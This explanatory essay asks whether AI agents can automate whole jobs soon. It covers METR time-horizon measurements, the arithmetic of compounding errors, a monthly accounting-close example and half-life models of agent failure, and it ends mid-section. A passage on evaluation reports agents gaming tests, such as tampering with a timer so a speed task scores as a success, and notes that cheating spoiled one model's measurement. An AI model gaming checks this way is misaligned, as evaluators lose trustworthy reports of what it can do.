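# Can AI take over whole jobs within a few years? Long tasks, reliability and the evidence

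## What it means to hand a job to AI, and the case against it happening soon

Automating a job with AI means giving a person's paid work to a computer system that can read, write, plan and operate other software. The systems that might do this run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are the best known. Few people still dispute that these models do many short office tasks well. People disagree about whether AI will do complex jobs from start to finish without supervision within a few years or much later.

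### Agents, tasks and jobs

A language model on its own only takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a model that acts in many steps, using tools such as a browser, files or a code editor, and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. Definitions vary, and the working one in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is simply an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

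*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI models on bookkeeping work, reproduces parts of one agent's run. The agent had to compare a law firm's record of costs advanced to clients with the firm's main ledger and explain every difference. It listed the files, read five sheets of a workbook, filtered the ledger for one client's case and wrote a short program to look for bills it might have missed. It gave its answer after 19 turns and 41 tool calls.

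The software that runs those commands and passes the results back to the model is called the harness, or scaffold. It also gives the model tools, stores its notes and restarts it when it stops. Evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together, according to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, so a failure may come from either. How much the harness matters is unsettled. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, concludes that the harness is often what limits the length of task an agent can complete. But when Benchek and colleagues swapped a plain harness for one that mirrors a real accounting deployment, the average score rose by only 1.2 percentage points. In bookkeeping, at least, most of the room for improvement seems to be in the models.

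A task here means a coherent piece of work that has one goal and can't trivially be split into independent pieces. The definition follows *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people or copies of a model could do them in parallel. Debugging a complicated system is different because each fix exposes new problems, which make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

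A job usually combines several tasks, and the combination can change. Economists explain it by a trade-off, which *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies to AI. If two specialists each do one task, the employer pays each of them for only one skill, but handing over the work takes time. If one person does both tasks, there is no hand-off, but the employer pays for both skills all day. A worker who only checks the end of a chain of AI steps doesn't need the skills for the steps in between, which makes broad jobs cheaper, while easier hand-offs favour narrow jobs. Firms may therefore reorganise jobs even when AI fully automates none of the tasks in them, a possibility that *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) takes from recent economic theory.

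*How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) describes how a dedicated job can stop being viable while some of its tasks still need a person. If AI absorbs enough of the recurring work, the rest may make more sense as occasional specialist review than as a full-time job. So a person can lose a job that AI can't fully do. The objection examined below is about AI doing whole jobs, so even if it is right, it offers employees only limited comfort.

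### Assistance, delegation and full automation

When AI assists, a person does the work and uses AI for parts of it. Most advice to accountants is still about using AI this way. For example, *How GenAI can save you time during the accounting cycle* (2025), from ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, recommends using AI to speed up preparation and review at the end of an accounting period.

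With delegation, a person hands over a whole task and reviews the result. Fortune (2025) gives the example of an agent at the consultancy McKinsey that monitors a mailbox for project proposals from potential clients. A human must check its output, but the time needed to review a project still fell from 20 days to two. Programmers also routinely work this way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do and 20% of the decisions on how to do it. Each instruction led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred.

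A job is fully automated when AI does everything the job requires and no person routinely finishes, checks or corrects the work. The job would still count as fully automated if someone audited the work occasionally, but not if a colleague read every report before it went out.

Evidence on how people supervise agents suggests that going from delegation to full automation is a bigger step than removing the last bit of review. In Anthropic's data, newcomers let Claude Code act without approving each action in roughly 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Yet the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%, because they were watching for trouble instead of approving every action. Human effort also doesn't fall in proportion to the number of interventions. A researcher at METR (2026) argues that an agent that needs help half as often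 will probably fail in more complicated ways, each of which takes a person longer to resolve.

### Four things that "long" can mean

Arguments about long tasks go wrong easily, because people use the word for four different quantities.

One measure of a task's length is how long a skilled person would need to do it. METR uses this measure for an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task at which it predicts the agent will succeed with a given probability, usually one half. The skilled person is assumed to be new to the project. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours, and an employee who knows the material would often be faster.

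Another is how long the agent runs. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a short run can cover a lot of work. In early 2026 the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. These figures aren't directly comparable with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, a leading model at the time, because METR counts the time a person would need for the work. Anthropic also points out that real users interrupt Claude and that Claude stops to ask questions, neither of which happens in METR's tests.

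Tasks also differ in the number of steps, meaning decisions or actions, between start and finish, which Chen and colleagues call a task's horizon. The count depends on how a step is defined. The law-firm reconciliation was 19 steps long if a step is one turn of the model, and 41 if it is one use of a tool.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at one time. It differs from the number of steps, which is a property of the task. A harness can carry a long task through a small window by summarising as it goes, though it may lose important information. Anthropic engineers kept a coding project going for hours by dividing it among three agents, one to plan, one to build and one to evaluate, with written notes to carry information from one session to the next. Even a model with an enormous window may start each session with no memory of earlier ones, which makes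 it hard to continue work across sessions.

### The objection

People who doubt that AI will take over complex jobs soon tend to offer one or two reasons at a time. Put together, the reasons make an argument with five premises:

1. Complex jobs consist of long chains of steps, in which later steps depend on earlier ones.
2. AI agents fail more often as tasks get longer.
3. Employers need far better than even odds of success before they leave work to an agent.
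4. Much of the work has no clear test of success and depends on knowledge that people gain on the job.
5. These gaps will not close within a few years.

If all five are true, AI will not fully automate complex jobs in that time.

The first three premises work together, and much of their force comes from simple arithmetic. TechSpot's *Software engineer on the real state of AI agents* describes a blog post by the systems engineer Utkarsh Kanwat. He supposes that an agent gets each step right 95% of the time, which gives it a 36% chance of completing 20 steps without a mistake. Kanwat says the software businesses depend on must be at least 99.9% reliable. His calculation is correct, but it assumes that any mistake makes the whole task fail and that neither the agent nor anyone else corrects mistakes.

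The reliability an employer needs from an AI agent depends on the work. METR's researcher thinks some tasks, where failure is costly and hard to spot, are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. Accounting has many such tasks. A commentator for ICAEW notes that 99.9% accuracy on a ledger of 10,000 records still leaves ten wrong, and any of them could be critical. Far lower reliability would be enough for a first draft that somebody will rewrite anyway. These differences matter to forecasts because the best-known time horizons are for a 50% success rate. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, observes that the task length an agent can manage depends strongly on the reliability required.

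The premise about unclear success and knowledge gained on the job would hold even if agents never made mistakes. An agent could carry out every step correctly and still chase the wrong customer for payment, because nobody had written down that the owner agreed to wait. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and have results that no algorithm can score. METR's own tasks are cleaner than most jobs, and agents did substantially worse on them when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

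All of this describes agents as they are today. The only forecast among the premises is that the gaps will last, and the conclusion depends on it. The other four premises could be true in December 2026 and employers could still be handing over whole jobs in 2029. The forecast is also the hardest premise to support from today's failures, because it depends on how fast those failures are disappearing.

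Kanwat finds the argument convincing. Aaron Levie, the chief executive of the software company Box, largely agrees, and told Fortune (2026) that agents remain poor at the context-heavy work that makes up most jobs. The OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy also largely agrees, and in October 2025 he expected agents to need another decade. Forecasters who project the recent growth in task length a few years ahead are mostly unconvinced. Start-ups such as Digits are unconvinced too. Digits has raised over US$97 million and talks of automating "the entire accounting process", according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* (2025).

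### An example: closing the monthly accounts

Accounting is a good test of the argument because the work is procedural enough to look automatable, and an error can affect many other figures. At the end of each month, a company's bookkeeper "closes the books" by finalizing the record of what the company earned, spent, owned and owed. Benchek and colleagues sort this work into four kinds: posting bills and invoices, reconciling records with one another, building schedules for costs that belong to a different month from the payment, and comparing the results with the budget to explain any differences.

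Suppose a small company gives its monthly close to an AI agent, and the close takes 200 steps, each of which depends on the ones before. The number is rounded to make calculation easy, but it is plausible, since five tasks the size of the law-firm reconciliation would take 205 tool uses.

Suppose that at step 12 the agent meets a bill for $6,000, the premium for a year's insurance, and posts all of it as a cost of the current month. Only $500 belongs there, and the other $5,500 should go on the balance sheet as a prepayment, to be charged as a cost over the next eleven months. Nothing looks wrong at first, because the money did leave the bank, so the bank reconciliation works, and debits still equal credits. But the month's profit is now $5,500 too low, and so is any figure the agent derives from it, such as the estimate of tax due. The insurance is missing from the schedule of prepayments.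 When the agent compares costs with the budget, it finds a jump in insurance and writes a plausible explanation of it for the owner. The next month opens without the prepayment and shows no insurance cost. All this can happen even if the agent performs the remaining 188 steps correctly on the figures it has.

The bill is invented, but mistakes like this are common. In the law-firm reconciliation, the agent missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the firm had recorded as an expense instead of an asset. The account where the fees belonged showed zero in both records, and the agent took the match as a sign that nothing was wrong. Benchek and colleagues classified 74 failures by the three best models. Most were reasoning errors, and none came from misusing a tool. In seven cases, the model had worked out a correct figure and later dropped or contradicted it.

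Errors also carry over from month to month. In 2025 the research group Penrose had models keep the books of a real software company for a year. Public Accountant reports that the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month, but that the gap later grew to more than 15%, or about half a million dollars.

Benchek and colleagues tested newer models in July 2026 and found a large gap between ability and reliability, which is how consistently an agent succeeds when the same kind of task comes up again. Given eight attempts at each of 160 tasks, no model got more than 21.5% of them fully right at least once, and no model got more than 2.6% right all eight times. Models would probably do better in an ordinary month, because the test's builders deliberately kept tasks on which earlier leading models scored badly. They also left out tasks that required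 asking a colleague a question, though asking one might have been enough to handle the insurance bill correctly.

The chain of 200 steps is also harsher than real bookkeeping because it assumes that one early error spoils the result. In a real close, many steps are independent, so a mistake in the insurance schedule doesn't affect the payroll entries. Bookkeepers also build in checks, some of which would catch a misplaced premium. Treating the work as an unbroken chain, as the objection does, therefore favours the objection as much as possible.

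## How task length is measured and how fast it has grown

METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to do it, because a count of steps depends on what one calls a step. This puts trivial and very hard tasks on one scale and lets researchers compare a model from 2019 with one from 2026. METR's figures are the best-known evidence on the objection's second premise, that agents fail more often as tasks get longer.

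### From timed people to a time horizon

A program can grade the result of every task in METR's suite. For most of 2026 the suite held 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) gives "implement this function" and "train this classifier" as typical instructions.

METR first had professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks. It generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the AI agents and asked them to work as fast as they could. It paid them extra for speed or success, according to the blog post *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. An attempt failed if the person gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours.

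About four people typically try each task. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is less affected by one very slow person than an ordinary average. If three engineers finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes, the geometric mean is 60 minutes and the ordinary average is 70. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, for instance because too few people had succeeded, and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

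METR then uses a small practice set to choose a harness for the model, and runs the resulting agent six times on each task in a larger set, about a thousand runs in all. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated and check that its text allowance was large enough. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Each run ends in success or failure. To turn a thousand such results into one number, METR fits a curve for each agent:

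logit(p) = a − b · log₂(t)

Here t is the time a human takes to do a task, and p is the agent's chance of success. The logit of p is the natural logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p). A more capable agent has a higher a. Its chances fall as tasks get longer, with each doubling of t lowering the logit by b.

At a 50% chance of success, the odds are even and their natural logarithm is zero, so on the curve the 50% horizon is the t where log₂(t) equals a/b. At 80%, the odds are four to one and their natural logarithm is about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is about 1.39/b doublings shorter than the 50% horizon.

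For example, METR's first estimates of Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons were 289 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. The longer horizon is 10.7 times the shorter one, or 3.4 doublings, so the slope b is 1.39 divided by 3.4, or about 0.4. This means each doubling of a task's length cuts the agent's odds of success by a third. On this curve, Opus 4.5 has a 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 22% for a 40-hour task. So the premise that agents fail more often on longer tasks holds in METR's data, but the decline is gradual, with no sudden drop at any particular length.

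When two models have different slopes, how they compare can depend heavily on which horizon is used. *tdko's Shortform* (2025), posted on the forum LessWrong, gives GPT-5's first figures as 137 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which makes its slope, b, nearly 0.6. Opus 4.5 had twice GPT-5's 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon was only two minutes longer. Such a difference in slope may reflect how agents' errors arise, but some of it could be noise. When Nguyen and Fithian gave every model the same b, as an earlier METR research note had done, the curves predicted results on unseen tasks better by almost every measure they used. With a common slope, the 80% horizon is the same fraction of the 50% horizon for every model.

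Employers might prefer a 99% horizon, but METR doesn't publish one. The curve for Opus 4.5 would put it at about seven seconds, but that estimate is unreliable. METR says a proper measurement would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have grown at similar rates.

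The 50% success rate at a model's horizon is also an average across tasks, many of which the model either always or never completes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found that when 26 models repeatedly attempted tasks, all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The standard curves would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. An employer could therefore use an agent for work well beyond its 80% horizon if they could tell in advance which tasks it always gets right, but they couldn't identify those tasks from human time alone.

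### From two seconds to a working week

The idea comes from Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, a little more than tripling each year. It rose from two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues attributed the growth to better reasoning, better use of tools and more reliable execution. The 80% horizons were about a fifth as long but followed a similar trend.

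The seven-month doubling time was a rough estimate. In its announcement of the paper (2025), METR was fairly confident only that the rate was between one and four doublings a year. The shape of the growth up to that point was clearer, since an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola (a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date).

In January 2026 METR revised its tasks and re-estimated many of the horizons. The table below uses the revised figures for models from 2023 to 2025 and the best available figures for earlier and later models. The ranges are METR's 95% confidence intervals.

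| Model | Year | 50% horizon | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | original suite only |
| GPT-4 (March version) | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
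| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | at least 16 hours | above the old suite's reliable range |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | about a work week | new suite, mostly estimated human times |

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a revision that added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The estimated doubling time since 2019 remained about seven months, but the estimate fell from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for those released since 2024.

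Some of that apparent acceleration came from the change in tasks rather than from the models. The new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for the newer GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also changed the software that runs the tests, but this had a smaller effect. On the old tasks, the new software lowered the estimate for Opus 4.5 only from 289 minutes to 270.

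Readers still drew bold conclusions from the new numbers. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a LessWrong post, estimated a doubling time of about three and a half months from recent models, though it warned that the choice of tasks might explain the speed-up. The different rates also cause confusion in the press. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, but the paper that introduced the plot found seven months. Four months is close to the January revision's rate since 2023.

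The next models exceeded expectations. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes forecasting in January 2026 that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year.

 

In February, Claude Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. That figure includes METR's March correction of a statistical mistake. By March, Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more.

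On 20 November 2026 METR published a new version of the chart. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents results from a suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week. The horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase it tenfold in a year. However, the models did much worse on the new tasks that call for judgement.

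A doubling every 3.6 months is near the top of the range METR gave in March 2025. METR calculated then that if the trend continued for another two to four years, general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. Agents reached week-long software tasks, with a 50% chance of success, in 20 months, but whether they can do a wide range of other tasks that long is a separate question.

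### Why the old suite ran out

METR's *February 2026 progress report* notes that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. That was ample when the best model had a horizon of 50 minutes, but no longer was by February 2026. Cotra counts 19 software tasks in the suite that would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably.

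To estimate an agent's 50% horizon, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that horizon. If the agent passes most of the hardest tasks, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of runs. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 stretches from 5.3 to 66 hours, and why METR warned in May that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The figure for Mythos Preview is best read as a minimum.

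Longer tasks are harder to add because someone has to complete them to establish how long they take. Of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five. The rest had estimates. The November suite relies even more on estimates, which Faisal reports make up most of its human times. So for the newest models, it is uncertain both how often they succeed and how long the tasks take people.

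Cotra also doubts that very long horizons mean much. A month-long software project, unlike an hour of debugging, can usually be divided into parts, so a team may finish it sooner than one person could. Under METR's definition, a project that splits cleanly into week-long pieces is a set of week-long tasks. If most large projects are like that, an agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might keep a project of any size going. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it, and dividing six months of work cleanly could take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need.

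Cheating is a separate problem that longer tasks don't solve. An agent asked to make a program run faster might tamper with the timer instead, and the scoring program would record a success. If METR lets the result stand, it credits the agent with work it didn't do. If METR changes the result to a failure, it may underrate an agent that could have done the work without cheating. If METR leaves the run out, it has less evidence, possibly on the tasks that matter most.

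When cheating is rare, the way it is scored hardly affects the curve. When it is common among the longest tasks, different scoring methods can produce different horizons, and none is clearly right. Cheating spoiled the measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR usually searches the runs with language models and keywords, then has several people review the suspicious ones and re-score them where necessary. In the January revision, it also changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. Even when reviewers can establish that an agent cheated, they can't determine how it would have done without cheating.

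### How far to trust the human times

METR fits its curve as if the human time for each task were known exactly, but these times are often based on only a few people, and sometimes on none. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable. Their intervals widened by 14%, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.

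If every estimate of how long a task takes people is too long by the same factor, every horizon is too long by that factor as well, and the doubling time stays the same. At the current pace, an error of 2.3 times amounts to a little over four months of progress. Whether agents will manage month-long tasks in 2027 or 2030 therefore depends much less on the exact horizon today than on whether the growth continues.

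An error that varies with task length would do more damage. ErnestScribbler points to one that METR's public data can't rule out: stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks. The times for hard tasks would then be too short relative to those for easy tasks, and the horizon would be growing faster than it appears. Estimated times could bias the results in either direction. If experts overestimate how long a week's work takes, the newest models look better than they are. Since the estimates are concentrated among the longest tasks, they seem a more important weakness than the small number of people per task.

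Two other biases affect the horizons in opposite directions. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and counting them raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. But METR also says its human times are probably too long because they come from newcomers to the work, and times that are too long would overstate the horizons.

Nguyen and Fithian question whether tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. Across METR's suite as a whole, longer tasks are harder. But when Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight line in METR's formula with a flexible curve, the curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, human time barely predicts how hard a task is for a model. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases that look the same on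 METR's chart.

The curves predicted unseen results better than the straight-line version on all 12 measures tested. The corrections mainly affect models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era. For the strongest models, the methods give nearly the same estimates. The criticism therefore changes the estimates for 2023 and 2024 more than those for 2026.

They also calculated an ability score for each model from its results across all the tasks. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly, and more closely than the improved horizons they had estimated did. METR's chart seems to be a good record of the models' ability at software tasks, even where its labels in minutes are misleading.

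The same problem could return with the longest tasks. When Nguyen and Fithian wrote, METR's tasks went up to about 30 hours, and the two researchers saw no reason why difficulty should keep rising in the same way beyond that. If 40-hour tasks are little harder for AI than 15-hour ones, horizons could jump without much improvement in the models, while a steep rise in difficulty could make real improvement look like stagnation. The November suite extends into this range, so its 3.6-month doubling time deserves more caution than the earlier rates.

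### Horizons outside software

According to METR, an eight-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs. METR times people who are new to the work, and its tasks come from a few technical fields. Most jobs also involve other people and have no automatic test of success.

In follow-up work, METR found similar exponential growth in other domains, but from different starting points. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a model with a horizon of a week in one kind of work might have a horizon of minutes in another. We therefore can't infer much about an agent's horizon in accounting from its horizon in programming.

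The concept itself works badly in some fields. Nguyen and Fithian cite a METR study of video understanding that found little connection between how long tasks took humans and whether AI succeeded at them. They also cite work by Mertens and colleagues that found the same weak connection across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This complicates the objection's second premise. Agents clearly fail more often on longer software tasks, but in much other work, task length is a poor predictor of whether an agent will succeed.

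Results on clean tests and real work may differ greatly even within technical fields. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares METR-style horizons with internal data from OpenAI and Google on research tasks. At 80% success, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google.

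Those ratios are rough, because Naam derives the METR-style horizons from the models' scores on a general index of AI capabilities. Still, only a very large error in that conversion would close the gap. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap would mean that real work was about 18 months behind the tests. But Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the METR-style one between June and October 2026, so the delay may be getting longer.

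## How small error rates add up over a long task

An agent's step accuracy, p, is the probability that it performs a single step correctly. If success on one step doesn't affect the chance of success on the next, the chance of getting two steps right is p × p, and the chance of getting n steps right is p^n. When the task needs every step and nobody corrects mistakes, p^n is also the chance that the whole task succeeds.

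For the 200-step monthly close, a step accuracy of 99% gives a 13% chance of correct accounts. At 99.9% the chance is 82%, and at 99.99% it is 98%. At Kanwat's figure of 95%, about one close in 28,500 would be correct. A quiz of 100 one-step questions would barely distinguish an agent with 99% accuracy from one with 99.9%, yet the first would get the accounts wrong in most months and the second in about two months a year. To get the close right 99 times out of 100, an agent must make no more than one mistake in about 20,000 steps.

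By the same formula, agents can complete longer tasks as their error rates fall. For small error rates, the number of steps an agent has a 50% chance of completing is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. That is 69 steps at an error rate of 1%, 693 at 0.1% and 6,931 at 0.01%. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the feasible task about ten times longer, whatever chance of success is required. If the error rate halves every seven months, the feasible length doubles in the same time. The formula therefore supports the premise that agents fail more often on longer tasks, but not the premise that the gap will last.

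Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, used the formula in 2023 talks to argue against language models. These models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. He assumed that each token has some small chance e of making the answer wrong in a way that later tokens can't correct. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks towards zero as answers get longer. He concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

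The prediction has held up poorly. Language models still write token by token, yet the longest 50% horizon has grown from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about a work week. The algebra was right, but the error rate e was not fixed, and most errors were not fatal. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked out 24 unrelated arithmetic expressions per run. It got all 24 right in 99.9% of runs while writing about 54 tokens for each expression. If every bad token ruined the answer, fewer than one token in a million could have been bad. It seems much more likely that the model wrote some bad tokens and recovered.

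### From steps to minutes

An agent's steps are harder to count than expressions in a list. The philosopher Toby Ord avoided the problem by using minutes of human working time instead, in Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). Suppose that a task still on course always has the same chance of going wrong in the next minute of human-equivalent work. Statisticians call this chance the hazard rate; "failure rate" will do here. Cutting a task of t minutes into many tiny pieces and applying p^n to them gives

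S(t) = 2^(−t/T50)

where S(t) is the chance of completing the task and T50 is the agent's 50% horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same law, so T50 is a half-life. An agent with a half-life of one working day has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work and a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. It makes no difference whether one treats an hour's work as a single piece or as six pieces of ten minutes.

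Under the same formula, the horizon for any other success rate p is T50 × log₂(1/p). The 80% horizon is 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon, and the 90% horizon is 0.15 times as long. The 99% horizon is about 1/69 as long, and the 99.9% horizon is about 1/690 as long.

Ord converted these fractions into waiting times. Each additional nine of reliability (from 99% to 99.9%, for example) shortens the feasible task about tenfold, and the feasible length must then double 3.3 times to return to where it was. That would take roughly two years at the seven-month doubling time in the original METR paper, or one year at the 3.6 months reported in November 2026.

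Ord compared the curve with METR's data by eye and found that it fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable number instead of two. He took this as indirect evidence that agents fail at long tasks because the tasks contain many subtasks, failing any one of them means failing the whole task, and agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes. The ratio of the first to the second is 0.25. The half-life model predicts 0.32, and the difference is within the margin of error.

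Across AI models, though, the half-life model tended to underestimate the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. It predicts that the 80% horizon will be about three times shorter, but the later version of METR's paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gives 80% horizons that are four to six times shorter. The two horizons have grown at similar rates, which is consistent with a failure rate that falls by the same factor at every point in a task. But as Ord pointed out, that would be true whatever the shape of the curve.

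### Where the half-life model misses

The mismatch is clear for Claude Opus 4.5. The half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes from its 50% horizon of 289 minutes, but METR first reported an 80% horizon of 27 minutes.

The revised task suite doesn't remove the problem. METR raised the 50% horizon to 320 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 103 minutes. In a LessWrong comment, Thomas Kwa of METR put the organization's own 80% figure at 42 minutes, for a model Kwa took to be Opus 4.5.

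One possible reason is that tasks of the same length can be very different. Suppose that 16% of tasks at every length are impossible for the agent, perhaps because they depend on a diagram it can't read, and that on the rest it has a constant failure rate and a half-life of 386 minutes. Its chance of success on a randomly chosen task of length t minutes is then 0.84 × 2^(−t/386). This gives 50% at 289 minutes and 80% at 27 minutes, which are the figures METR reported for Opus 4.5.

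| Human time for the task | METR's curve for Opus 4.5 | One half-life of 289 minutes | 16% impossible, half-life of 386 minutes for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 minutes | 80% | 94% | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% | 87% | 75% |
| 289 minutes | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% | 32% | 35% |
| 40 hours | 22% | 0.3% | 1% |

The impossible tasks lower the success rate on short work, where the agent would otherwise hardly ever fail, so the curve starts lower and falls more gently. In this example, no agent can reach 90% success, however short the task. The agent's failure rate stays constant throughout any task it can do. But attempts at the impossible tasks fail early, so someone who read the curve as a record of one process would conclude that the agent is more likely to fail at the start of a task than later.

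The success rate in the example still falls too fast on the longest tasks. To get near METR's 22% at 40 hours, the example would need another group of long tasks that the agent nearly always completes. Such tasks exist, since Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated runs at a task usually all succeed or all fail.

Jonas Moss reached a similar view in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) by estimating each task's difficulty separately from its length. Tasks of the same length varied greatly in difficulty. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss's 80% horizon is about 21 minutes on tasks of average difficulty for their length, but only 0.8 minutes on tasks drawn at random, because hard tasks lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. The 21-minute figure is close to the 19 minutes that the half-life model gives from METR's revised 50% horizon of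 an hour. For the model Kwa took to be Opus 4.5, Moss's figure for tasks of average difficulty is around 110 minutes, and the half-life model predicts 103. These two matches are weak evidence that agents have something like a half-life on tasks of a given difficulty.

Kwa and Alex Barry, a statistician who works with METR, dispute the size of Moss's effect. They replied that METR's method already comes close to measuring success on a random task, because it fits the curve to all tasks of a given length together. Barry's own model, which also allows for differences in difficulty, produced 80% horizons about twice METR's, while Moss's random-task horizons are far below METR's. Barry suspected that the results differed because Moss included tasks whose human times are only estimates.

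A similar curve can also arise without any accumulation of errors. *Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score*, a LessWrong post, applies the principle behind chess ratings, treating a task as an opponent whose strength is measured by its length. In the simplest version, an agent with a 50% horizon of T50 succeeds at a task of length t with probability T50/(T50 + t). Its 80% horizon is then a quarter of its 50% horizon, which is exactly the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For Opus 4.5, this gives an 80% horizon of 72 minutes, which is still longer than the measured figure. Success may fall with length because longer tasks pose harder problems, so the decline doesn't establish the objection's assumption that agents fail by accumulating small mistakes.

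### Does the failure rate fall during a task?

An agent might also become less likely to fail as it works. If most failures come from misunderstanding the assignment or choosing a bad approach, an agent that gets through the first hour without failing has probably avoided those mistakes.

Hamilton (2026) tested this by refitting METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long patients or machine parts survive. It adds one number, κ, to the half-life model:

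S(t) = 2^(−(t/T50)^κ)

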